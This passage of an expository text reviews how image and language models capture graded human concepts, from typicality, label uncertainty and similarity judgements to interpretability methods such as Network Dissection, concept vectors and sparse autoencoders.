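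The raters agreed closely. When the researchers split them into two random halves, the two sets of average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the orderings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. A score of 0.92 is roughly the highest a network could reach.

The three networks, OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, had learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. Lake and colleagues used each network's probability for the right category as its typicality rating. The rank correlations with the human ratings averaged 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet and 0.63 for GoogLeNet. An older kind of program, which counts simple local features of an image, reached only 0.28 although it used 1,300 examples of each category. So a large set of photographs is not enough on its own to produce the human typicality order.

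In a second analysis, the researchers averaged the activation vectors of all the training images of a category at each layer and treated the average as the category's prototype. They then measured how similar each new photograph's vector was to this prototype. The match between these similarities and human ratings improved steadily from layer to layer and reached 0.67 at the top, the same as for the output. The graded order is therefore already present in the activation space of the last layers.

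The match between the networks' typicality ratings and people's varied a lot between categories. OverFeat scored 0.82 for bananas but 0.38 for teapots, where GoogLeNet scored only 0.07. These figures are rough because each category had only 16 pictures, but some of the disagreements have a plausible cause. People preferred yellow bananas without spots, whereas OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly. People may have compared the pictures with an ideal banana instead of an average one, since most real bananas have flaws. They also rated bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat did the opposite. ImageNet contains few bed pillows, so the network's pillow ratings may depend on which pillows people photograph and upload.

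### What an output probability measures

Softmax is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. If a photograph gets logits of 2.0 for "cup", 1.5 for "bowl" and −1 for "vase", the probabilities are about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. Halving all three logits changes the probabilities to about 0.50, 0.39 and 0.11. The photograph and the ranking of the labels are the same, but the photograph's degree of being a cup has apparently dropped from 0.60 to 0.50.

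The size of the logits depends on training as well as on the picture. Once the right class has the highest logit, scaling up all the logits raises its probability further. Doubling the three original logits, for example, raises the probability of "cup" from 0.60 to 0.73. Training rewards high probabilities for the right class, so it tends to keep enlarging the logits of images that the network already classifies correctly, whether or not they are good examples of their category.

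Scaling the logits can even change which of two pictures gets the higher probability for "cup". Suppose one picture has a logit of 1.8 for "cup" and 0 for each of two other labels, while another has 1 for "cup" and 0 and −9 for the others. The first picture has the higher probability for "cup", 0.75 against 0.73. If all the logits are halved, the second is ahead by 0.62 to 0.55, because the first has two other labels with substantial probability and the second has only one. The correlations in the typicality study depend on such comparisons, but in practice the choice between logits and probabilities made little difference. When Lake and colleagues used the logits directly, the average correlations were 0.65 for OverFeat, 0.67 for AlexNet and 0.69 for GoogLeNet.

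It remains unclear whether the probability measures membership, typicality or confidence. In Hampton's model, membership levels off for clear members while typicality keeps rising. Softmax probability also levels off as the logit rises, but this does not show that the probability measures membership and the logit typicality, because softmax, like the σ in a probe, produces the same curve even for categories with sharp boundaries. A rank correlation could not detect whether a measure levels off or keeps rising, since it depends only on the order of the values.

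The way the networks learn suggests that the probability mainly measures confidence. During training, the ideal output for an image is the share of such images that carry a given label. An odd-looking teapot that everyone recognises always carries the label "teapot", so its ideal probability is 1, the same as for an ordinary teapot. If a network gives the odd teapot a lower probability, this is probably because unusual examples are harder to classify. The output would then correlate with typicality without measuring it. The 2015 study asked only about typicality, but researchers could test this explanation by collecting separate ratings of membership and typicality for the same pictures, including borderline ones.

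### Robins, penguins and the average bird

Kinds of thing can also be more or less typical of a category, as robins are more typical birds than penguins. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, compared typicality of this sort in 27 categories and found a much weaker match for image models. For the human data, 250 people had 30 seconds to name as many members of a category as they could. A kind's typicality was the share of people who named it.

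For the image models, the researchers collected at least 20 pictures of each kind, averaged their activation vectors, and measured how close this average was to the average for the whole category. The best image model, a large network called ViT-Huge, had a mean rank correlation of 0.146 with the human data, and the worst had 0.015. AlexNet, the oldest, came second with 0.140. The researchers tested language models in the same way on the names of the kinds, and these did better. The best reached 0.429, although one scored only 0.094.

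The gap between 0.67 in the earlier study and 0.146 here is probably due more to differences between the two tests than to differences between the networks. How many people name a bird within 30 seconds depends partly on how familiar its name is, which a photograph doesn't show. Language models have an advantage because text contains information about how people use words. The categories here were also broad, such as birds and weather, whereas the 2015 study used categories that the networks had learned to name.

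Averaging over pictures was necessary because a study that used only one picture of each kind could have found very different correlations depending on which pictures it used. In a pilot test on birds with the network VGG-19, Vemuri and colleagues drew one random picture of each kind and repeated this 100 times. The correlations ranged from −0.247 to 0.469 and averaged 0.094, compared with 0.242 for the averaged pictures.

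Combining the image model AlexNet with a language model raised the correlation to about 0.50. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers fitted the combination to the same human data they scored it on, and, as they point out, adding a second predictor can never make such a fit worse. CLIP, which learned from pictures together with their captions, gives a fairer hint that language helps. Its image representations alone reached 0.265, well above any model that had learned only from labelled pictures.

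### Prototypes, examples and boundaries

A good correlation does not show what produces the match. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, compared three explanations using an existing experiment in which about 30 people saw five pictures from one category and chose the most and the least typical. They kept only the 785 categories in which all five pictures were clear members, so differences in judged typicality cannot come from doubts about membership.

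Each explanation gives a picture with activation vector *x* a different score:

- prototype: −‖*x* − *μ*‖² / 2*s*², where *μ* is the average vector of the category
- exemplar: log Σᵢ exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*s*²), where the *x*ᵢ are the vectors of known members
- decision bound: *w* · *x* + *b*, as in the output layer of an ordinary classifier

Here ‖*x* − *μ*‖ is the distance between two points in activation space, and *s* sets how fast the score falls with distance (it can differ between the first two formulas). The prototype score is highest at the centre of the category. The exemplar score is high wherever many known members are nearby. The decision-bound score keeps rising with distance from the boundary, so extreme examples score higher than central ones.

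Inbar and Golan applied the three formulas to the activations of five networks, which gave 15 models. Random guessing would match a person's choice of the most and least typical pictures 5% of the time. The best model, a prototype in the activations of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, matched 15.3% of the time. Predicting a person's choice from the other participants' choices was correct 32.75% of the time. On the floor-to-ceiling scale that Garg proposed for probes, the best model therefore covers about 37% of the gap between chance and this human-based prediction.

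No model was significantly better than all the others, so the result does not show whether prototypes or stored examples are the better account. The decision-bound models classified new images much more accurately than the other two kinds but had no such advantage in predicting typicality. Drawing a boundary between categories and predicting typicality seem to be partly separate abilities. Simulations showed that the 15 models make different predictions, so a larger experiment could distinguish them. The existing one has only one set of five pictures for each category.

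### Fifty-one opinions about each blurry picture

People also disagree about which category a picture belongs to, and the amount of disagreement is another graded quantity. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured this disagreement for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cat, dog, ship and truck. More than 2,500 people each labelled 200 images by clicking on one of the ten category names. The resulting data set, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each image.

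To compare a network with people, the researchers used the cross-entropy

*H* = −Σₖ *h*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *h*ₖ is the share of people who chose class *k* and *p*ₖ is the network's probability for it. Lower values mean a better match. Suppose 60% of people call a picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. A network that gives "cat" 0.99 and "dog" 0.01 scores 1.85, and one that gives 0.60 and 0.40 scores 0.67, the lowest possible value for this picture. An ordinary accuracy test would treat the two networks as equal, since both answer "cat".

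Peterson and colleagues tested eight network designs. They first trained the networks on 50,000 ordinary images, each with one label. They then trained them further on 9,000 of the test images, using various kinds of labels, and scored them on held-out test images. The table gives the cross-entropy with human labels for two of the designs.

| Labels in the further training | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
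| no further training | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| one ordinary label per image | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| average human labels for the whole category | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| human labels for the particular image | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Ordinary classifiers reproduced human uncertainty only after training on it. Averaging the predictions of all eight ordinary networks improved the match, giving 0.41, but classifiers trained on human uncertainty still matched people more closely. Accuracy was not a guide to the match either, since the most accurate of the eight designs was not among the three closest to people.

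However, much of the improvement did not require information about particular images. The labels in the third row, which give every cat picture the same ten shares, account for 0.12 of VGG's improvement of 0.20 over ordinary labels. DenseNet reached 0.36 with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and uses no human judgements. A large part of the original mismatch was therefore probably just overconfidence, which smaller logits would also reduce.

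Training on human labels changed more than the scale of the logits. In a separate experiment, Peterson and colleagues measured how often a network's second choice matched the second choice in the human labels. This measure depends only on the ranking, so rescaling the logits does not affect it. Networks trained on human labels did about 5% better on average than networks trained on ordinary labels.

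People disagree about CIFAR-10H images mostly because the pictures are hard to make out, not because the categories are vague. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers chose them partly because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of objects from separate categories. Better photographs would settle most of these disagreements, unlike those over Labov's vessels. A network that matches the human judgements in CIFAR-10H has learned something useful about when a picture is hard to make out, but it may have learned nothing about borderline cases.

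Like the votes on whether an elevator is a vehicle, CIFAR-10H records only one answer per person, so its vote shares do not show whether individuals hesitated. For a related data set, CIFAR-S, each person was asked to give probabilities for up to two likely classes and to rule out impossible ones. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) trained networks on these data. Networks that learned from the full human distributions were less confident about the images that people found uncertain, but this pattern largely disappeared when networks learned only from the most popular label. The finding from CIFAR-10H therefore seems to hold for individual hesitation too.

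### Matching human doubt without human labels

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested whether a network can match human uncertainty more closely without being trained on it. An ordinary classifier learns only which label goes with an image. Their networks also learned which images are likely to occur, using the same logits for both tasks. Softmax gives the probability of each class, while the sum Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ) over the logits *z*ₖ serves as a score for how likely the image is. Softmax discards this information. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies the sum by about 22,000 but leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

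The parameter α sets the balance between the tasks, from 0 for classification alone to 1 for modelling images alone. The researchers trained networks at 11 values of α on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and used the human labels only for the final comparison. The networks matched human uncertainty best at α = 0.8. Those near 0 usually found the most popular label but underestimated how uncertain people were. Those near 1 spread their probabilities more widely but lost some of the difference between categories.

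So part of the match can arise without human labels, given a suitable training goal. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that people hesitate over visually unusual images, and a network can learn what is visually unusual from pictures alone. They say that they arrived at this explanation after the fact and that it still needs a direct test.

It is hard to say how close the best network came to people. The researchers give 0.55, the cross-entropy between independent groups of people, as the human limit. But VGG and DenseNet scored 0.34 and 0.32 in 2019 after training on human labels, so networks can score below 0.55. The figure may be high because the groups were small and their label shares noisy. Cross-entropy also improves when an overconfident network just becomes less confident, so a fairer comparison would first rescale every network's logits to fit the human labels as well as possible,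 and then check whether α = 0.8 was still best.

Other work suggests that rescaling matters but is not enough. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) measured the gap between a network's confidence and the share of human labels that agree with it. For one network, a recalibration method that needs only each image's most popular label cut the average gap on CIFAR-10H from 4.29% to 1.57%. Because the gap is averaged over many images, a network can do well on this measure while being wrong about which images are ambiguous.

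*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) compared two encoders (the part of a network that produces the activations for the output layer), one trained on single labels and the other on full distributions of human labels. With the encoders frozen, accuracy was about the same for both, but the second gave a much better fit to human disagreement. It appears that training on single labels can remove information about ambiguity from the activations, or at least make it hard to recover, and that adjusting the output cannot restore it.

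### Which of three objects is the odd one out

Typicality and disagreement concern one category or one picture at a time, whereas similarity judgements can show whether a network arranges the whole range of objects as people do. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures, say of a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The task has no rating scale, so people cannot differ in how they interpret one. Some choices are obvious, but people disagree about others, such as the choice between a knife, a table and a candelabra.

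Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used 1.46 million such choices about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. For each trio, they measured the similarity of the network's activation vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, took the most similar pair, and counted the remaining picture as the network's choice. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time, and because people disagree, even the best possible predictor would match it only about 67% of the time.

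Networks that classified images better did not agree noticeably more with people's choices. Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.099. Agreement depended much more on the training data and training objective than on the network's size or design, which made little difference.

The researchers then applied a linear transformation, which multiplies every activation vector by the same matrix to change how much each direction affects similarity. They fitted the matrix to human choices and tested it on other objects. After this transformation, the best models, trained on captioned pictures or very large labelled collections, agreed with people 60 to 61.5% of the time, about four fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. Much of the structure of human similarity judgements is therefore present in these networks, though with different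 weights. More data of the same kind may not close the remaining gap, since models trained on 400 million and 6.6 billion images did about equally well.

How well the models agreed with people also depended on the subject. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the trios by the property that best explained the human choice. Properties related to food and animals were easy to recover from the activations, but those related to sport or royalty were much harder, especially in networks trained only on ImageNet. A crown and a throne do not look alike, and training a network to name each of them does little to place them close together. Models trained with captions or on very large datasets did much better on sport.

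Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, examined which properties people and networks share. They treated the network VGG-16 as another participant and recorded its choices for 20 million trios of objects. They then described each object by a short list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and fitted these numbers to reproduce the choices. Each position in the list is a dimension, such as being food-related or round. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

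Similarities between objects in the two descriptions correlated at 0.55 overall, and the best-matched single dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. Raters who did not know where each dimension came from sorted them all by type. They found that most human dimensions concerned meaning, such as belonging with food or technology, while the network relied more on visual properties, such as being green or stringy, or on mixtures of meaning and visual properties. CLIP showed the same tendency, but less strongly.

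Even a dimension that closely matched a human one could stand for something different. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal" and gave high values to many animals, but it also gave high values to cages and mesh, and very low values to some pictures of animals. Mahner and colleagues had checked the network's dimensions with standard methods, such as marking the parts of an image that mattered and generating new images with high values. These checks had seemed to confirm the labels, and only the comparison with people revealed the mismatch. Someone who saw only the top-scoring pictures would have concluded that the network had a general concept of an animal, but a mixture of textures and backgrounds that often accompany animals may explain the dimension better.

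The same study found many trios in which people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. This limits what we can infer from any of the agreement scores. Two systems may both choose a candelabra as the odd one out, one because the remaining objects are animals and the other because they are furry.

### Concepts from text and words like "many"

A language model can learn some of the human arrangement of concepts without pictures. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed the language model LLaMA3-70B a few descriptions of things with the matching words, then gave it a new description and asked for the word. They used the model's internal vector for the new description as its representation of the concept. Similarities between these vectors had a rank correlation of 0.776 with human ratings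 of word pairs, compared with 0.464 for an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

On the odd-one-out task, the model's vectors agreed with people 52.4% of the time, although the people had judged pictures and the model had read only text. The best image models reached 60 to 61.5%, but those figures came after a transformation fitted to human choices, so they are not directly comparable. Another test makes it unlikely that the model was simply copying. Xu and colleagues gave it the same description it would have to name, paired with a nonsense label. At first it repeated the label, but as they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly produced the right word.

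None of these comparisons used terms chosen for being vague. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) used such terms to compare people with models that take both pictures and text. In the study, 203 people used a slider to rate the accuracy of statements such as "There are many horses in the image" for pictures containing between 2 and 100 objects of one kind. The data set has 20,300 ratings of 1,089 pictures. The exact number of objects in each picture was known, but as with Mary's siblings, the number does not settle where "many" begins. Ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, and those for "few" and "a few" fell. Object size had a smaller effect.

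The researchers asked five models to describe the amount of objects in each picture and recorded the probability each model gave to each statement as an answer. The best model's probabilities correlated with human ratings at 0.54 for "a lot of" and 0.52 for "many", but only 0.22 for "some". Two of the five models hardly distinguished between the terms. The resemblance to human ratings disappeared when the question asked how to describe the image without mentioning the amount. These were fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

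Wong and colleagues also asked models to rate the statements directly, from 0 to 100. Two of them mostly failed to produce numbers, and the researchers conclude that appropriateness is not gradable for such models in this kind of test. Asking for a rating and measuring a probability can therefore give different results for the same model. A probability that rises smoothly with the number of horses may reflect how often people write "many" about such scenes, so it does not show that the model can judge how well the word fits.

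## How concepts are spread over the units of image models

A network can group pictures much as people do without any single unit that stands for cats or stripes. Researchers have looked for concepts inside image models in single units, in directions through a layer's activation space, and in large sets of directions that a second network learns. Their findings depend partly on the method, because each method can make a concept look more concentrated or more scattered than it is.

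### One unit at a time

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which compares each unit of a network with a list of labelled concepts. It needs photographs in which people have marked the pixels that show a lamp, a tree and so on. In the networks they studied, each unit scans the whole image and produces a map of activations. The program enlarges this map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels where the activation is in the top 0.5% of that unit's values. It then measures how far these pixels overlap with the ones labelled, say, "lamp":

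IoU = Σ |*A* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*A* ∪ *L*|

Here *A* is the set of pixels kept in one image, *L* is the set labelled "lamp", the bars denote the number of pixels in a set, and the sums run over all images. Suppose a unit's maps cover 10,000 pixels in total, the lamps cover 12,000, and 4,000 pixels belong to both. The score is then 4,000/18,000, or 0.22. The original study counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This unit's score is well above that threshold, although 60% of its pixels lie outside any lamp.

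Network Dissection found units for things the network had not been trained to identify. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the example of a network that was trained only to classify scenes but developed a unit for airplanes, which helped it recognise airfields and hangars. But many units don't match a single concept. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found units that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Network Dissection would label such a unit with whichever of the two concepts overlapped better with the unit's activations.

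Conversely, several units of the same network typically learn slightly different versions of one category, according to López-Rubio's *Throwing light on black boxes*. A concept may also extend over several layers. Räz cites a 2014 experiment in which researchers froze some layers of a trained network and retrained the rest. Freezing only part of a run of middle layers gave worse results than freezing the whole run, which suggests that these layers had come to depend on one another. One would expect both the mixed units and the categories shared among units if representations are distributed.

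### Directions fitted to example pictures

If many units carry a concept together, it makes more sense to look for the concept as a direction in activation space than in a single unit. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors, which let a researcher choose any concept by collecting pictures of it. For "striped", the researcher gathers perhaps a hundred pictures of striped things and a hundred random pictures, then fits a linear probe to tell the two groups apart from their activations at one layer. The probe's weights give the direction of the concept vector *v*, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points to the striped side.

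The new step was to calculate whether moving along *v* would make a particular answer more likely. For an image *x* and a class *k*, such as "zebra", the sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*z*ₖ(*h*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *h*(*x*) is the layer's activation vector and *z*ₖ is the logit for the class. The gradient ∇*z*ₖ lists how fast the logit rises as each unit's activation rises. For a layer of two units with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. A step of 0.1 along *v* would therefore raise the zebra logit by about 0.014. The overall score for the concept is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 are positive, it is 0.8.

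A direction fitted to meaningless examples can also get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the fit with many different sets of random pictures and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from chance. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept that barely affects the logit can score as high as one that largely determines it.

A concept vector usually has some weight on nearly every unit, but this is weak evidence that the network spreads the concept over all of them. An ordinary fitting program gives a small weight to any unit that happens to help separate the examples. The sparse probes used on AlphaZero have the opposite bias, toward putting weight on only a few units.

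### What the examples leave open

Räz's more basic objection is that a set of examples does not determine which concept they are examples of. If the striped pictures mostly show zebras and tigers, they also mostly show furry, four-legged animals, and the fitted direction may track fur. Adding striped shirts and awnings would rule out fur, but the direction could still track parallel edges in general, which radiators and bookshelves also have. The examples may also give no indication of where "striped" stops applying, because a researcher who wants a clean set tends to leave out the doubtful cases, which matter most for a vague concept.

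Network Dissection picks the best label from a fixed list, which may not include the concept that the network uses. People can inspect the images without such a list, but their interpretations are still ambiguous because one region of an image fits many descriptions. Räz suggests that where a person sees a plane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

Räz proposes two remedies. The first is to combine methods that can fail in different ways. For example, feature visualisation generates an artificial image that activates a unit or direction as strongly as possible, so it does not depend on a set of example pictures. If it produces stripes for a direction that came from striped examples, the label "striped" is more credible. The second is to build artificial data sets that label intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as the final classes, so that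 researchers know exactly what each picture contains.

Räz acknowledges that the first remedy has limits, because methods can agree and still be wrong. For example, Mahner and colleagues found a dimension in VGG-16 that several standard checks, including generated images, seemed to confirm as "animal", although cages and mesh also scored high on it. The second remedy resembles what researchers did in 2026 with edited photographs of birds.

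### Three features in two units

A mixed unit for cats and cars looks like a defect, but it could result from efficient packing. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues worked out in detail in 2022, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction. The activation vector is then a weighted sum,

*x* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *f*ⱼ,

where *f*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *a*ⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features in any one picture.

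Take a layer with two units, whose activations can be negative, and three features: stripes, wheels and fur. Two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but three can be spaced evenly around a circle:

- stripes: (1, 0)
- wheels: (−0.50, 0.87)
- fur: (−0.50, −0.87)

The first unit alone cannot distinguish wheels from fur, because its activation is −0.50 for both, but the two units together can. To read off a feature, multiply the activation vector by the feature's direction, add up the products, and replace a negative result with zero. Packing works well only if few features are present at once. A picture with only wheels gives 0 for stripes, 1 for wheels and 0 for fur, which is correct. For a picture with stripes and wheels, the vector is (0.50, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the features are right but their strengths are halved. With all three features present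 at strength 1, the vector is (0, 0), the same as for a picture with none of them.

Someone who knows only the activation vectors has to infer the features from them, and different combinations of features can give the same vector. Stripes alone at strength 1 give (1, 0), but so do stripes at strength 2 with wheels and fur at strength 1 each. The first combination has a total strength of 1 and the second has a total of 4. Choosing the combination with the smaller total gives the right answer as long as features are rare.

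### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns this preference into a training goal. It is a second network, trained on the activation vectors of the first, and it has two parts:

- encoder: *z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*))
- decoder: *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

The encoder calculates a strength *z*ⱼ for every feature in a large dictionary, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of *D*, in proportion to these strengths. *b* is a constant vector. In the small case above, the rows of *E* and the columns of *D* would be the three directions, and *b* would be zero. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

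‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation vector, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The directions are usually kept at a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Many newer versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest strengths for each input.

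No person supplies labels or examples, so Räz's objection does not apply until someone names a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it. The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn the wrong features. Suppose every striped object in the training pictures also has wheels. These objects share the vector (0.50, 0.87), which the autoencoder can rebuild from separate stripe and wheel features with a penalty of 2, or from one "striped vehicle" feature with a penalty of 1. Training therefore favours the merged feature, even if the first network represents stripes separately.

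### Matching features to labelled birds and objects

Autoencoders became popular for language models in 2023 and for image models soon after, at first mainly because of appealing examples. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on image models so far in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders on the image vectors of two networks, CLIP and DINOv2 (which learned from photographs without labels or captions). They compared the autoencoders' features with two sets of human labels, one for 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and one for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

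They treated a feature as on if its strength was above zero and scored the match by

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where the precision *P* is the share of the feature's pictures that have the attribute, and the recall *R* is the share of pictures with the attribute that switch the feature on. If a feature is on for 40 birds, of which 30 have striped breasts, and there are 60 such birds in all, then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.5 and *F*₁ is 0.6.

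Small groups of features matched the labels better than single features did, with a group counted as on if any of its features was on. In one set-up, Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 features, but half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. In another, groups of up to ten features matched the object labels with an average *F*₁ of 0.40 above that of an untrained autoencoder. All versions scored well below linear probes trained on the same image vectors, so the features capture only part of the information about the labels that the vectors contain.

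Some mismatches are of the kind Räz predicted. The best feature for "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The features for birds with orange upper parts responded to orange plumage anywhere on the body. The score for the "striped breast" features is too low, because one of the pictures counted against them showed a striped bird with the wrong label.

Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a picture at a time, so that they could test it separately from the attributes that usually appear with it. The generator gave a bird a striped breast instead of a plain one, or removed an umbrella from a street scene, and was supposed to leave the rest of the picture unchanged. After filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They then checked whether the features matched to the new attribute became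 active and those matched to the old one became inactive, and many did. But among TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's bird vectors, the larger dictionaries matched the labels better and responded to the edits much worse, so some of their good matches were probably coincidences or side effects of something else in the picture.

The groups matched to attributes that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged also switched in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, which the researchers regard as low. Faulty edits by the image generator may explain some of these switches, since the researchers estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs that passed the automatic filter contain such edits. Even a perfect edit from plain to striped adds edges and contrast, so edited pairs narrow down what a feature tracks but don't fully determine it.

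### Why one concept needs several features

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace part of the splitting of concepts into groups of features to the autoencoder rather than the network itself. DINOv2 divides an image into small square patches and computes an activation vector for each. An ordinary autoencoder handles each patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change its training goal. But real objects cover neighbouring patches, and the researchers confirmed that neighbouring activation vectors resemble each other more than distant ones.

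In scene photographs with a label on every pixel, the best single TopK feature for a class reached on average 57.5% of the *F*₁ of a linear probe for that class. Mencattini and colleagues raised this to 65.4% by adding a second set of features, for fine local detail, and a term that penalises changes in the main features between neighbouring patches. The features then covered whole regions of grass or ceiling with fewer holes, but the autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately, especially their fine detail. DINOv2 was the same in both cases, so the original method caused at least some of the fragmentation in the features.

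A concept may also need several features because it has parts. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, trained one autoencoder on CLIP's patches and another on its vector for the whole image. They then fitted a sparse table of links that predicts the whole-image features from the patch features. For 11 broad categories such as birds, they compared the links with parts that people had annotated, such as head, wing and tail. The links matched these parts with an *F*₁ of 0.893, compared with 0.714 for counting which features occur together. Part features therefore predict whole-object features in a sensible pattern, but because the researchers fitted the links outside CLIP, the result does not show that CLIP assembles its representation of a bird from those parts.

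A concept that needs five features is spread over several entries in the dictionary. Even a concept with one feature may be spread over a thousand units, because each feature is a direction, and a direction can involve every unit in the layer.

The features do worse on other measures. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and data set. All of them reconstructed the activations well, with *r*² between 0.89 and 0.99. To test whether the features made sense, they had a language model read captions of patches from five pictures that strongly activated a feature, guess the concept, and then predict the feature's strength in other pictures. The correlation between predicted and actual strength averaged at most 0.43, partly because the captions leave out much of what is in a patch. In a small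 survey with 16 people and two features, which the model had described as branches and water, the model's success on a picture correlated with people's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Across the 27 combinations, most of the usual quality measures did not agree with one another.

### Random features and repeated runs

A large dictionary will contain some features that match a label by luck. Klotz and colleagues found that untrained autoencoders matched the labels better as the dictionary grew, so they subtract the untrained score as a baseline. Trained autoencoders did clearly better than untrained ones, which scored close to zero on the edited pictures. By contrast, a popular score that measures how similar the pictures that most strongly activate a feature are to each other was about the same for trained, untrained and random features.

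*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a harder comparison, on language models. Each feature was given a random direction, which training could turn by at most 37 degrees. A language model's descriptions of what activated these features scored 0.87 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for fully trained features. This baseline is only partly random, since 37 degrees leaves a lot of freedom in a space of over 2,000 dimensions. But completely fixed random directions also did as well as trained ones in one set-up of another test, with an accuracy of 0.70. That test measured how well the single best feature could identify things like a text's topic. A feature that is easy to describe, or that matches a topic, is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network represents separately.

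Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Rare attributes were also a problem in the bird study, where the features matched to purple underparts responded most strongly to four birds whose underparts were not purple.

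Another check is to train the autoencoder twice on the same image network, so that any difference between the two dictionaries comes from the autoencoder. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compared runs on DINOv2 that differed only in their random seed. After pairing up the features as well as possible, it found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. It proposed building every direction as a weighted average of representative activation vectors, which made the dictionaries much more similar.

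Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the improvement to the starting directions, which were the same for all the runs with the remedy but random for the ordinary runs. The table shows the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the paired features of two runs, for DINOv2 and for the language model Pythia.

| Autoencoder | DINOv2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
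| with the remedy, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary autoencoder with a shared start was the most stable. In a longer experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave random starts to both the ordinary autoencoders and those with the remedy, and the runs with the remedy differed more from one another than the ordinary runs did. The DINOv2 figures come only from pictures of rabbits, so they may not hold for other images. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that even where two runs learn similar directions, they often assign different strengths to the same input, so a picture may count as an instance of a feature in one run but not in the other.

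### Spread out but not graded

These studies give good evidence that image models spread information about many concepts over many units, but a concept can be spread this way without being graded. Suppose a Go network has a layer of 1,000 units, and a group being in atari shifts every unit's activation by 0.03, some up and some down. A single unit reveals almost nothing about atari, because other features move it by larger amounts. But if the effects of those other features cancel out, a probe that adds up the shifts with the right signs gives 30 when a group is in atari and 0 otherwise, so the concept is sharp even though it is spread over every unit in the layer.

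Conversely, a single unit could represent the ratio of a vessel's width to its depth. Its activation would rise smoothly from narrow mugs to shallow bowls, so the representation would be graded but not distributed. It would not be vague either, just as a record of people's heights is not vague.

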